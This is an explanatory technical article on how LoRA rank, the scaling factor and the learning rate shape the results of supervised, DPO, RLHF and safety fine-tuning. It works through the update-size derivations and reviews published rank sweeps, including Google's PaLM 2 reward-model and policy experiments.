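# How LoRA rank affects the quality of DPO, RLHF and safety training

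## What a rank sweep varies and what it measures

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes large neural networks, chiefly language models, by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a substitute for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. LoRA needs fewer computing resources. Its main setting is the rank, a whole number that limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can use. Developers now use LoRA for preference training, which pushes a model towards responses that people prefer, and for safety training, which applies much the same methods to provocative or dangerous requests. A rank sweep repeats a training run at several ranks and compares the resulting models. Researchers disagree about the rank above which models stop improving. Some put it below ten, others in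 the hundreds.

### The adapter and its size

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Each one, W, takes in a list of d_in numbers and puts out a list of d_out numbers. LoRA replaces W with

W' = W + γBA

where B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W, and r is the rank. On its way through the added matrices (together, the adapter) the input first shrinks to r numbers in A and then expands to d_out numbers in B. Whatever the training data, the change to W can respond to at most r independent features of the input and can shift the output in at most r independent directions.

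The scaling factor γ is a fixed number that multiplies BA. Users normally set it through a constant called alpha (α), and Hu and colleagues compute γ as α/r. Rank and alpha are separate arguments. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, has one example script with rank 256 and alpha 16 and another with rank 1 and alpha 32, so γ is 1/16 in the first and 32 in the second. The scaling rule matters to a sweep because changing the rank can also change how far each training step moves the model.

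Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially computes exactly what the original does, at any rank. Gradient steps change A and B but not W. After training, the developer can add γBA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

A holds r·d_in numbers and B holds r·d_out, so LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in·d_out. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA trains 8,192 at rank 1, 131,072 (about 0.8 per cent as many as full fine-tuning) at rank 16, and about 2.1 million (an eighth as many) at rank 256. The adapter would hold as many numbers as the matrix it modifies only at rank 2048. LoRA saves more memory than the adapter's size suggests, because the usual optimizers also store running averages of the gradient and its square for every number they train. *Bayesian Low-rank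 Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives avoiding this extra memory as a main reason for using LoRA. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The size of a LoRA adapter depends on both its rank and which weight matrices the developer adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text, and many later researchers did the same. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, recommends adapting every weight matrix, especially those in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. In one comparison, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although the two had almost the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Two papers that both use rank 8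 may therefore be testing different interventions.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token, usually before any preference training. The SFT set for OpenAI's InstructGPT models had about 13,000 prompts, with example responses written by hired labelers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

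A reward model learns from comparisons in which labelers see two or more responses to a prompt x and mark which they prefer. The model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score R(x, y) for a response y. It is trained to score the preferred response y⁺ higher than the rejected response y⁻. The loss for one pair is −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

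Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the average of

R(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy started. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this KL penalty, the policy can drift to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are no longer reliable. In a LoRA version of RLHF, the reward model and the policy can each have an adapter, so there are two ranks to sweep.

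Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above, whose best policy has an exact formula. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward as β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

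−log σ( β·log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β·log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. If the reference is the starting model, both logarithms are zero while B is zero, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, for every rank. The preference probability implied by the loss reaches 90 per cent when the two logarithms differ by about 22 if β is 0.1, or 4.4 if β is 0.5. DPO sweeps with different values of β therefore require adapters of the same rank to change the policy by different amounts.

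### The outcomes

*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100 per cent because people disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and its reward models predicted preferences with 72.4 per cent accuracy for labelers in their training data and 69.6 per cent for other labelers. A reward model near that level has little room to improve at any rank.

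*Win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. In rank sweeps the judge is nearly always another language model, whereas InstructGPT was judged by people. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 Google study, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same response both times. AlpacaEval 2.0, a common benchmark with 805 fixed instructions, also offers a length-controlled win rate. A regression model estimates how much of the judge's preference is due to the difference in length, and the benchmark recomputes the win rate with that difference set to zero (*RainbowPO*, 2024).

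Such precautions are necessary because an LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order and length of the answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 kept its verdict on pairs of very similar answers in only 65 per cent of cases when they swapped the order. When they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in them, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 about 9 per cent. GPT-4 still agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of the votes that were not ties, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81 per cent). But its agreement with humans fell to about 70 per cent for pairs of models of similar quality and rose to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones. A judge is therefore least dependable when comparing neighbouring ranks in a sweep,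 which tend to produce similar models.

The *MT-Bench score* comes from the same paper. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the score is the average. It separates weak models from strong ones (2.61 for the untuned LLaMA-13B, 8.99 for GPT-4 itself) but is much less sensitive to how much a model has learned in fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model once on 4.8 million tokens of selected conversations and once on 370 million tokens. With nearly eighty times the data, the MT-Bench score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 37.3 to 47.1 per cent. A flat MT-Bench curve across ranks is therefore weak evidence that the ranks are equivalent.

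*Harmless rate* is the share of responses to provocative prompts that a judge calls harmless. Sidahmed and colleagues had the judge answer yes or no for each response. Their fully fine-tuned policy scored 96.6 per cent, which leaves little room for a higher LoRA rank to improve the result. *Refusal rate* is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. A high refusal rate is desirable on dangerous requests but not on ordinary ones. A model could achieve a perfect harmless rate by refusing everything, but it would be useless because it would also refuse ordinary requests.

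*Retained capability* is performance on tasks the preference data did not cover, compared with performance before training. InstructGPT's performance on public language-processing datasets fell during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to counter the decline. A sweep that measures only win rates cannot detect such a decline.

### Saturation, and two ways to run a sweep

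A metric saturates at the rank above which it no longer improves by more than its measurement error. For a win rate, that error depends heavily on the number of prompts. Saturation is specific to a metric, dataset and training method, so the same set of models can saturate at rank 4 on one metric and keep improving at higher ranks on another.

The result of a rank sweep also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A shared-rate sweep uses one learning rate for every rank. In a retuned sweep, the experimenter tries several learning rates at each rank and compares the ranks using the best one for each. The following win rates are invented to show how much the results of the two kinds of sweep can differ.

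| Rank | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.0002 | Best at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 55% | 62% | 57% | 62% |
| 256 | 58% | 61% | 52% | 61% |

Someone who chose a learning rate of 0.0002 at rank 8, and then varied only the rank, would conclude that rank 8 is best and that higher ranks do harm. At 0.00001, rank 256 comes out best. When the rate is retuned for each rank, as in the last column, rank 64 comes first, but all three ranks are within two points of each other, which may be too close to separate. A sweep with a shared rate gives the right order only if that rate suits all the ranks about equally well. Retuning is safer but takes several times as many runs. Thinking Machines Lab used it for ranks from 1 to 512.

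### The finding of 2021

The belief that very low ranks are enough goes back to the original LoRA paper. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to two tasks, WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) and MultiNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and varied the rank from 1 to 64. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent, which typically varied between repeated runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

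| Task and adapted matrices | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL, query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI, query only | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI, query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |

With adapters on both the query and value matrices (two of each layer's four attention matrices), rank 1 did about as well as rank 64, which trains 64 times as many parameters. Adding the value matrices helped far more than raising the rank. Hu and colleagues also compared the directions learned by the rank-8 and rank-64 adapters. The top direction overlapped substantially between the two, but most of the others did not, so they inferred that the extra directions were largely noise.

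Hu and colleagues wrote that a small rank should not be expected to work for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a language absent from its pretraining. Neither task in their table involved preferences or safety, and both have short answers that a program can check. The paper lists a single LoRA learning rate for GPT-3, 0.0002, so the table appears to be a shared-rate sweep. This matters because settings tuned at one rank might not suit others, as Hu and colleagues cautioned about a companion experiment on the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, where they had tuned some settings at rank 4. Across ranks from 1 to 1024 in that experiment, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts, peaked at rank 4, while the validation loss kept falling until rank 16.

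Later work on preference and safety training has produced three views of what rank does. The first is that the 2021 result carries over and single-digit ranks are enough. The second is that higher ranks help, as long as the scaling factor does not shrink the adapter too much as rank grows. The third is that many apparent effects of rank come from differences in step size and would disappear if the learning rate were retuned.

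## How rank, scaling factor and learning rate set the size of an update

The effect of rank on the size of a training step depends on the scaling factor γ and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The first step is easy to calculate exactly because B is still zero.

### The first training step

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix W. It has one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Before training, the adapted model is the same at every rank, so on the same data G is also the same at every rank. This is as true of DPO and RLHF as of SFT. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two adapter matrices are

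∂L/∂B = γGAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = γBᵀG

where L is the loss and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The gradient for A is zero because B is zero, so in the first step only B moves.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η. B becomes −ηγGAᵀ, and the change to the weights is

γBA = −ηγ²·G·AᵀA

The entries of A are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Each of the r rows of A contributes equally to AᵀA, whose average over random starts is rσ² times the identity matrix. The average weight change is therefore

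−ηγ²rσ²·G

This is a full fine-tuning step with the learning rate multiplied by γ²rσ². One factor of γ comes from the gradient of B, and the other from multiplying BA by γ when adding it to W. To make the step independent of rank, γ²r must stay constant, which means γ = α/√r. Standard scaling, γ = α/r, makes γ²r fall as 1/r, so the first step at rank 256 is a sixteenth as large as at rank 16.

Language models rarely train with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam or its variant AdamW, which adds weight decay, a gradual shrinking of the trained numbers. For each number, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. After one step both averages contain only one gradient, so the ratio is +1 or −1 and every entry of B moves by η, however large or small its gradient. The weight change is now

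γBA = −ηγ·sign(GAᵀ)·A

The factor of γ that came from the gradient has dropped out. What remains is again a sum over the r rows of A, each with the same average, so the step grows as γr. If the entries of A are normally distributed, row k of the average weight change is

−ηγrσ·√(2/π)·g_k/‖g_k‖

where g_k is row k of G and ‖g_k‖ is its length. Under Adam it is therefore γ = α/r that makes the first step independent of rank.

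Both results are averages over the random initialization of A. Results for individual draws vary around these averages, and the relative variation is larger at low rank. Both results also assume that σ² does not depend on r, which is true of the usual initialization. The Adam result further assumes that ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator that prevents division by zero, is negligible next to the gradients.

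### The theorem behind rank-stabilized scaling

The gradient-descent result is the core of a theorem that supports γ = α/√r, proved in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023). The paper calls an adapter rank-stabilized if, as r grows, inputs whose size does not depend on r produce outputs whose size does not depend on r, and the same holds for the gradients passed back from its outputs to its inputs. The theorem states that, on average over initializations, an adapter is rank-stabilized if and only if γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Training becomes unstable at a large enough rank if γ shrinks more slowly than this, and learning collapses if it shrinks faster.

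The proof extends the calculation above from one step of gradient descent to any fixed number of steps, assuming that γ goes to zero as r goes to infinity. In this limit A barely changes from its random initial value (the relative change is of order γ²), so every later step depends on rank in the same way as the first. The weight change after n steps is −ηγ²rσ² times the sum of n gradients, plus terms that vanish in the limit. Real runs are far from these conditions. They take hundreds or thousands of steps at finite rank, and most use an optimizer other than gradient descent.

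In the main experiment, Kalajdzievski used AdamW to fine-tune Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2048, with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices and the same learning rate of 0.00005 for every rank. Under standard scaling, the ranks reached similar losses, and some of the larger ones did slightly worse. Under rank-stabilized scaling, the loss improved with rank. Gradient norms (the overall size of the adapter's gradients) fell with rank under standard scaling, but under rank-stabilized scaling they started equal and stayed within about a factor of ten of each other. Kalajdzievski concluded that standard scaling slows learning at high rank, and that this may have misled Hu and colleagues into thinking very low ranks are enough.

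The gradient norms are weaker evidence for this than they look. At the first step, the gradient norm for B is proportional to γ√r whatever the optimizer, so it must be equal across ranks under rank-stabilized scaling and fall with rank under standard scaling. But AdamW divides out the size of the gradient before it takes a step. By the Adam formula, the first step at rank 2048 is the same size as at rank 4 under standard scaling, and about 23 times as large under rank-stabilized scaling. The high ranks in the rank-stabilized runs therefore had both more capacity and larger steps.

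To separate the two, Kalajdzievski tried six learning rates for rank 4 under standard scaling. The best was 0.0005, ten times the rate in the main experiment. It gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) of 1.863, against 1.836 for rank 2048 with rank-stabilized scaling at the original rate. Rank 4 did not catch up even with larger steps, which is evidence that a higher rank helps on this dataset. Testing whether the higher rank also needs rank-stabilized scaling would have required a run at rank 2048 with standard scaling and a higher learning rate.

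Some of the other checks test the theorem more directly. With plain gradient descent, the gradient norms followed the same pattern, and rank-stabilized scaling kept them even closer together than under AdamW. The theorem also covers the size of an adapter's outputs, but the activations Kalajdzievski measured after the adapters looked stable under both scaling rules. He suggests that normalization layers elsewhere in the network, the small size of the activations or averaging over all the layers may have hidden the effect.

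### An average of r terms

Thinking Machines Lab reached the rule for Adam by a shorter argument. BA is the sum of r simpler matrices b_i·a_iᵀ, where b_i is a column of B and a_iᵀ is the matching row of A. The loss depends on all of these terms in the same way, and their starting values have the same distribution at every rank, so after one step they all have the same expected value, which does not depend on r. Under standard scaling the adapter is α times (1/r)BA, and (1/r)BA is the average of the r terms. Averaging more terms reduces the variance but does not change the expected value. The argument needs an optimizer like Adam because the gradient for each b_i carries a factor of α/r, which under plain gradient descent would make the terms shrink as the rank grew.

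In the company's runs, learning curves at different ranks were so close at the start of training that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting. Kalajdzievski had also found that the curves for ranks 4 to 2048 coincided under standard scaling when he trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems with Adafactor, another optimizer that adapts its steps to the size of the gradient. Coinciding curves mean that high ranks learn as fast as low ones, as the averaging argument predicts for the early steps, although Kalajdzievski interpreted them as slowed learning at high rank. Rank-stabilized scaling makes high ranks learn faster.

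The same Thinking Machines Lab study also shows how far α and the learning rate can stand in for each other. Besides α, three settings affect how an adapter trains: the initial spread of A (init_A) and the learning rates for A and B (LR_A and LR_B), which are normally equal. For Adam with ε = 0, two of these four settings are redundant. If init_A and LR_A are multiplied by any positive number p, LR_B is multiplied by any positive number q, and α is divided by pq, the adapted model goes through exactly the same sequence of weights as before. A is p times as large throughout training and B is q times as large, but dividing α by pq cancels both factors in the product. The gradients also change in size, but Adam's updates don't depend on gradient scale when ε = 0.

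Two combinations of the settings do affect training. The product α·init_A·LR_B sets the size of the first updates. The ratio init_A/LR_A is roughly the number of steps it takes for A to move well away from its random initial values, because Adam changes each entry of A by about LR_A per step.

Switching from standard to rank-stabilized scaling at rank 256, without changing α, multiplies γ by 16. Dividing LR_B by 16 and leaving LR_A alone would undo the switch completely, apart from the effect of any weight decay. Most people use a single learning rate for both matrices. Dividing that rate by 16 restores the size of the first updates but also makes A change 16 times more slowly relative to its starting values, so the run would begin like the original and might then diverge from it. *LoRA Done RITE*, which proposes a different optimizer for LoRA, makes the related criticism that existing optimizers'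 updates depend on how the two factors are scaled or rotated, even when their product is the same.

These combinations may also explain a failure that Kalajdzievski reported. He dropped the scaling factor and instead divided the initial values of A by √r. Gradient norms at ranks 4 and 2048 started at the same magnitude, but training at rank 2048 became unstable. Under Adam, the first updates would be the same size as with γ = 1/√r, but init_A/LR_A is smaller by a factor of √r (about 45 at rank 2048), so A moves away from its random initial values much sooner.

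### What a shared learning rate favours

A rank sweep needs a rule for setting α. The simplest is to keep α fixed, with either standard or rank-stabilized scaling. Another common rule is to set α to the rank or twice the rank, which keeps γ constant under standard scaling. The table shows γ and the product γr, which determines the first step under Adam. The two fixed-α rules use α = 16.

| Scaling | Quantity | r = 1 | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 |
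|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, α = 16 | γ | 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Standard, α = 16 | γr | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Rank-stabilized, α = 16 | γ | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank-stabilized, α = 16 | γr | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Standard, α = r | γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard, α = r | γr | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

With standard scaling and a fixed α, a shared learning rate gives every rank a first step of the same size. With rank-stabilized scaling and a fixed α, the first step at rank 256 is 4 times as large as at rank 16 and 16 times as large as at rank 1. With standard scaling and α = r, it is 16 times as large as at rank 16 and 256 times as large as at rank 1.

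Whether larger steps help the high ranks depends on the learning rate. A rate tuned at a low rank makes the high ranks overshoot, while a rate that is too low for every rank gives them an advantage unrelated to capacity. The main rank-stabilized experiment tends to favor the high ranks in this second way, because its shared rate was a tenth of the best one found for rank 4. The same bias may affect Hugging Face's *Rank-Stabilized LoRA*, a DPO demonstration that compares γ = 1 with γ = 0.0625 at rank 256 using the same learning rate for both.

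### After the first steps

The first-step formula applies when A is still random and B has just begun to change. While B is small, changes in A have almost no effect on the product BA. As B grows, changes in A affect the product more, so the same learning rate changes the model more per step. Thinking Machines Lab found that by the end of its full SFT runs, the B matrices had larger spectral norms than the A matrices (the spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch an input). A learning rate chosen in a short trial can therefore be too high for a long run.

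Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analyzed how this affects the relation between rank and learning rate. They use their theory, Maximal-Update Adaptation, to look for the learning rate η at which each step changes the adapter's output by an amount that neither explodes nor vanishes as the rank r and the layer's width n both grow. To simplify the mathematics, they analyze a single adapted layer trained on one example for a fixed number of steps. They also replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every adapter weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

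For the usual initialization, with A random and B zero, the change in the output at each step is of the order of whichever is larger:

ηγr or η²γrn

The expression ηγr is the first-step result. The other expression, η²γrn, becomes the larger of the two once A has changed. A step changes each of the n entries in a row of A by η, in directions that match the signs of the input, so the signal that passes through A changes by about ηn. When this change is larger than the original signal, which is of order 1, the updates to B act on a signal proportional to η, and their effect is proportional to η². Holding η²γrn constant gives a best learning rate proportional to 1/√(nγr), whereas the first step alone would give 1/(γr).

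Chen and colleagues also analysed the reverse initialization, with B random and A zero. The table gives the predicted effect of rank on the best learning rate for a model of fixed width.

| Initialization | γ | Best rate from the first step alone | Best rate from Maximal-Update Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | constant (α ∝ r) | falls as 1/r | falls as 1/√r |
| A random, B zero | ∝ 1/√r | falls as 1/√r | falls as 1/r^(1/4) |
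| A random, B zero | ∝ 1/r | constant | constant |
| B random, A zero | constant (α ∝ r) | constant | constant |
| B random, A zero | ∝ 1/r | rises as r | rises as r until r = √n, then constant |

The paper's abstract says that in one regime the best learning rate "scales inversely with rank", but the rule the paper derives for that regime is the inverse square root, so a fourfold increase in rank halves the best rate. Based on the first step alone, one would expect the best rate to fall as 1/r. If a developer sets α = r and tunes the learning rate at rank 16, it will be four times too high for rank 256 by the Maximal-Update rule and 16 times too high by the first-step rule. With rank-stabilized scaling, the error is a factor of two or four. Because of the later stages of training, using the same learning rate for every rank biases the comparison less than the first step suggests, but some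 bias remains.

A rough calculation suggests that the first-step rule could stop applying early in a run of several thousand steps. For a layer of width 4096 and a learning rate of 0.0002, ηn is about 0.8, so in the single-example theory the movement of A matters within a few steps. Real batches should delay this, because they contain many different inputs that pull A in different directions. By the other measure, init_A/LR_A, A needs about 80 steps to leave its random start if its entries have a standard deviation of 1/√n.

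### Tests of the theory

Chen and colleagues tested three of the five combinations in the table: random A with γ = 1, random A with γ = 1/r, and random B with γ = 1. They trained with AdamW at ranks between 1 and 1024, trying learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. The seven models included small Llama and Qwen language models, an image classifier and an image generator.

With random A and γ = 1, the best learning rate fell by roughly one grid step for each fourfold increase in rank, as the theory predicts, although for Qwen2.5-3B it was the same at ranks 16 and 64. With γ = 1/r, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. They tended to be slightly lower at low ranks than at high ones, which the theory does not predict. The researchers attributed this to the theory's assumption that rank and width are large. Thinking Machines Lab also found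 a lower best rate at rank 1, so the formula may be least reliable at the single-digit ranks that matter most to the dispute.

With random B and γ = 1, the best learning rates again clustered tightly across ranks, and for most models they matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. Under the theory, both rates should vary with width n as 1/n, which would explain the match. A developer could therefore tune the learning rate with LoRA, which takes less compute, and reuse it for full fine-tuning. This setup also tolerated high learning rates better than random A. With random A and γ = 1/r, Llama-3.2-1B diverged at rates only slightly above the best one, so a small error in the rate can ruin a run even under a scaling rule that keeps the best rate similar across ranks.

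One of the tests trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on 500 school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. With random A, the ranks ranged from 1 to 256. The best learning rate depended on rank in the same way as in supervised training, and with γ = 1 the ranks reached similar peak rewards at their own best rates. Reinforcement learning was also more sensitive to a bad learning rate. At four times the best rate, reward fell to nearly zero both in full fine-tuning and in a rank-256 adapter with random B. With random A and γ = 1, a learning rate tuned at rank 16 would also be four times too high at rank 256. If that setup is equally sensitive, a sweep that uses one learning rate for all ranks could make rank 256 appear to fail completely when it only needed a lower rate.

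These results support the theory's two main predictions for ordinary LoRA: as rank increases, the best learning rate falls if γ is constant and stays nearly constant if γ = 1/r. However, the experiments used a single random seed, and the sizes of the shifts did not match the predictions exactly. Chen and colleagues did not test rank-stabilized scaling, so their experiments provide no direct evidence for the predicted fall of 1/r^(1/4). They also did not train on preference pairs. Their reinforcement learning checked answers by rule instead of using a reward model, and it had no KL penalty. DPO and RLHF start from the same first-step formula, but a KL penalty or changes in the policy's own responses could alter later gradients in ways that a theory of one layer and one example does not capture.

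### A disagreement about α

Both rules for Adam imply that at a fixed learning rate, the best γ should fall as 1/r, so the best α should be the same at every rank. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) instead reports that the best α rose with rank, though less than proportionally. Its experiments used AdamW to fine-tune Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on instruction and reasoning data, with the learning rate fixed at 0.00002, the best rate for full fine-tuning. The paper summarizes the trend as α = C√r, which under standard scaling makes γ equal to C/√r, the rank-stabilized form. The best values of α were 256 or more, far above the usual 16 or 32.

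The paper's explanation is based on curvature, which limits how large a step can be before training becomes unstable. At initialization, the average curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter's parameters is proportional to γ²r, the same quantity that appears in the gradient-descent calculation. Matching it to the curvature in full fine-tuning gives γ ∝ 1/√r. This is a reasonable guess, but matching curvature at initialization does not prove that the setting is best after an epoch of training with AdamW. The researchers also fixed the exponent at one half and fitted only the constant C, so their experiments show that the best α grows more slowly than rank, but not that it grows as √r.

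A more important claim is that a higher learning rate cannot make up for a small α. If a step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the weights change by

γ(B·ΔA + ΔB·A) + γ·ΔB·ΔA

Under Adam, the part in brackets, which is the useful part and which the paper calls signal, grows as αη. The last term, which the paper calls drift, grows as αη² and need not lower the loss. Raising α and lowering η in proportion therefore keeps the signal the same size and reduces the drift. This agrees with the invariances above, under which the same change leaves the first updates unchanged but makes A change more slowly. In the experiments, the lowest loss after retuning the learning rate kept falling as α rose, and it fell more at higher ranks.

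Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 on similar models and data and reported that it could not improve on its settings. This is hard to reconcile with *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*. Both results come from supervised training, so neither shows which α is best for DPO or RLHF. If the paper is right, a sweep that fixes α at 16 or 32 will understate how well high ranks perform, even when each rank has its own best learning rate.

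## Preference and RLHF sweeps that level off at single-digit rank

The strongest evidence that a small rank is enough for preference training comes from Sidahmed and colleagues at Google, who varied the LoRA rank of reward models and policies separately. On most tasks, rank 4 performed nearly as well as rank 16. In smaller experiments with the standard DPO loss, researchers also found little benefit from higher ranks.

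### The Google experiments

The fullest sweep, by Sidahmed and colleagues, tested ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16 on PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three PaLM 2 text models they trained (XXS, XS and S). They put adapters on every attention matrix but not on the MLP layers. They tried rank 32 only on Gemini Pro, which handles both images and text, and even then the adapter held less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters.

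The harmlessness preference data consisted of 42,000 comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into harmful responses and marked the less harmful of two. For helpfulness, the researchers used pairs of Reddit comments on the same post, where the preferred comment had more votes even though it had not been visible for longer. The summarization data contained 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For user-interface (UI) automation, they used recordings of people carrying out tasks in Android apps. They also reused the reward model for Reddit summaries to train policies that summarize text-message conversations.

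In the policy sweep, all ranks trained against the same reward model for each dataset, so the reward model cannot explain differences between policies. But the reinforcement learning algorithm also uses a value model, which predicts the reward and always had the same rank as the policy. A poor result at rank 1 could therefore come from the value model. The sweep also does not show how a rank-1 policy would do with a rank-1 reward model.

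The judge was PaLM 2 L, a larger model from the same family. For summaries, it chose between the policy's summary and one by an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S. For helpfulness, it predicted which of two answers Reddit readers were more likely to upvote. It judged each harmlessness response and each UI action individually.

### Reward models

The table gives the accuracy of the PaLM 2 S reward models in per cent.

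| Task | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| Helpfulness | 80.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 77.2 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| UI automation | 90.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

Rank 1 comes within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning on every task, and rank 4 does better than rank 16 on three of the four. A rank-16 adapter can represent every weight change that a rank-4 adapter can, so its lower scores must come from optimization, overfitting or chance rather than a lack of capacity. Whichever it is, it shifts harmlessness accuracy by up to 4 points in no consistent direction, so differences of 1 or 2 points elsewhere in the table are hard to attribute to rank.

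Only the UI automation accuracy rises with every increase in rank, by 1.4 points in total. On helpfulness, rank 1 is 1.3 points less accurate than rank 4. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this gap, since the held-out helpfulness data has about 18,000 pairs and the error of each accuracy is only about 0.3 points. The gap could still come from the training settings, which the researchers chose separately for each rank on this dataset.

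For questions about images, the Gemini Pro reward models at ranks 1 to 32 were 0.6 to 1.2 points less accurate than the fully fine-tuned one. The gap was smallest at rank 4 and largest at rank 32.

The smaller PaLM 2 models are a partial exception. On XXS, rank 8 beat rank 4 by 1.5 points on helpfulness and 1.3 on UI automation. On XS, rank 8 was 0.8 points ahead on helpfulness but 0.5 behind on UI automation. The researchers also tuned settings for rank 16 on XXS but report no accuracies above rank 8 for either model. The XXS reward models might therefore have improved further at higher ranks.

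### Policies

The table includes the SFT model, before any reinforcement learning, because a policy's starting point matters as much as its final score. The first row is the harmless rate, the next three are win rates, and the last is the share of UI actions the judge considered correct, all in per cent.

| Task | SFT | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
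| Harmlessness | 75.5 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Helpfulness | 50.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 50.0 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Message summaries | 50.0 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| UI automation | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

Rank 4 achieves 94 per cent of rank 16's improvement over SFT on both kinds of summary, 89 per cent on helpfulness, 78 per cent on UI automation and slightly over 100 per cent on harmlessness. Rank 1 is less reliable, with over 90 per cent of the improvement on summaries but 70 per cent on helpfulness, and it does no better than the SFT model on UI automation.

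Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, so its scores suggest how much ranks above 16 could add. It beats rank 16 by 1.7 points on helpfulness and 0.5 points on Reddit summaries, but scores lower on message summaries. If it was tuned well, a higher rank would gain little on these tasks.

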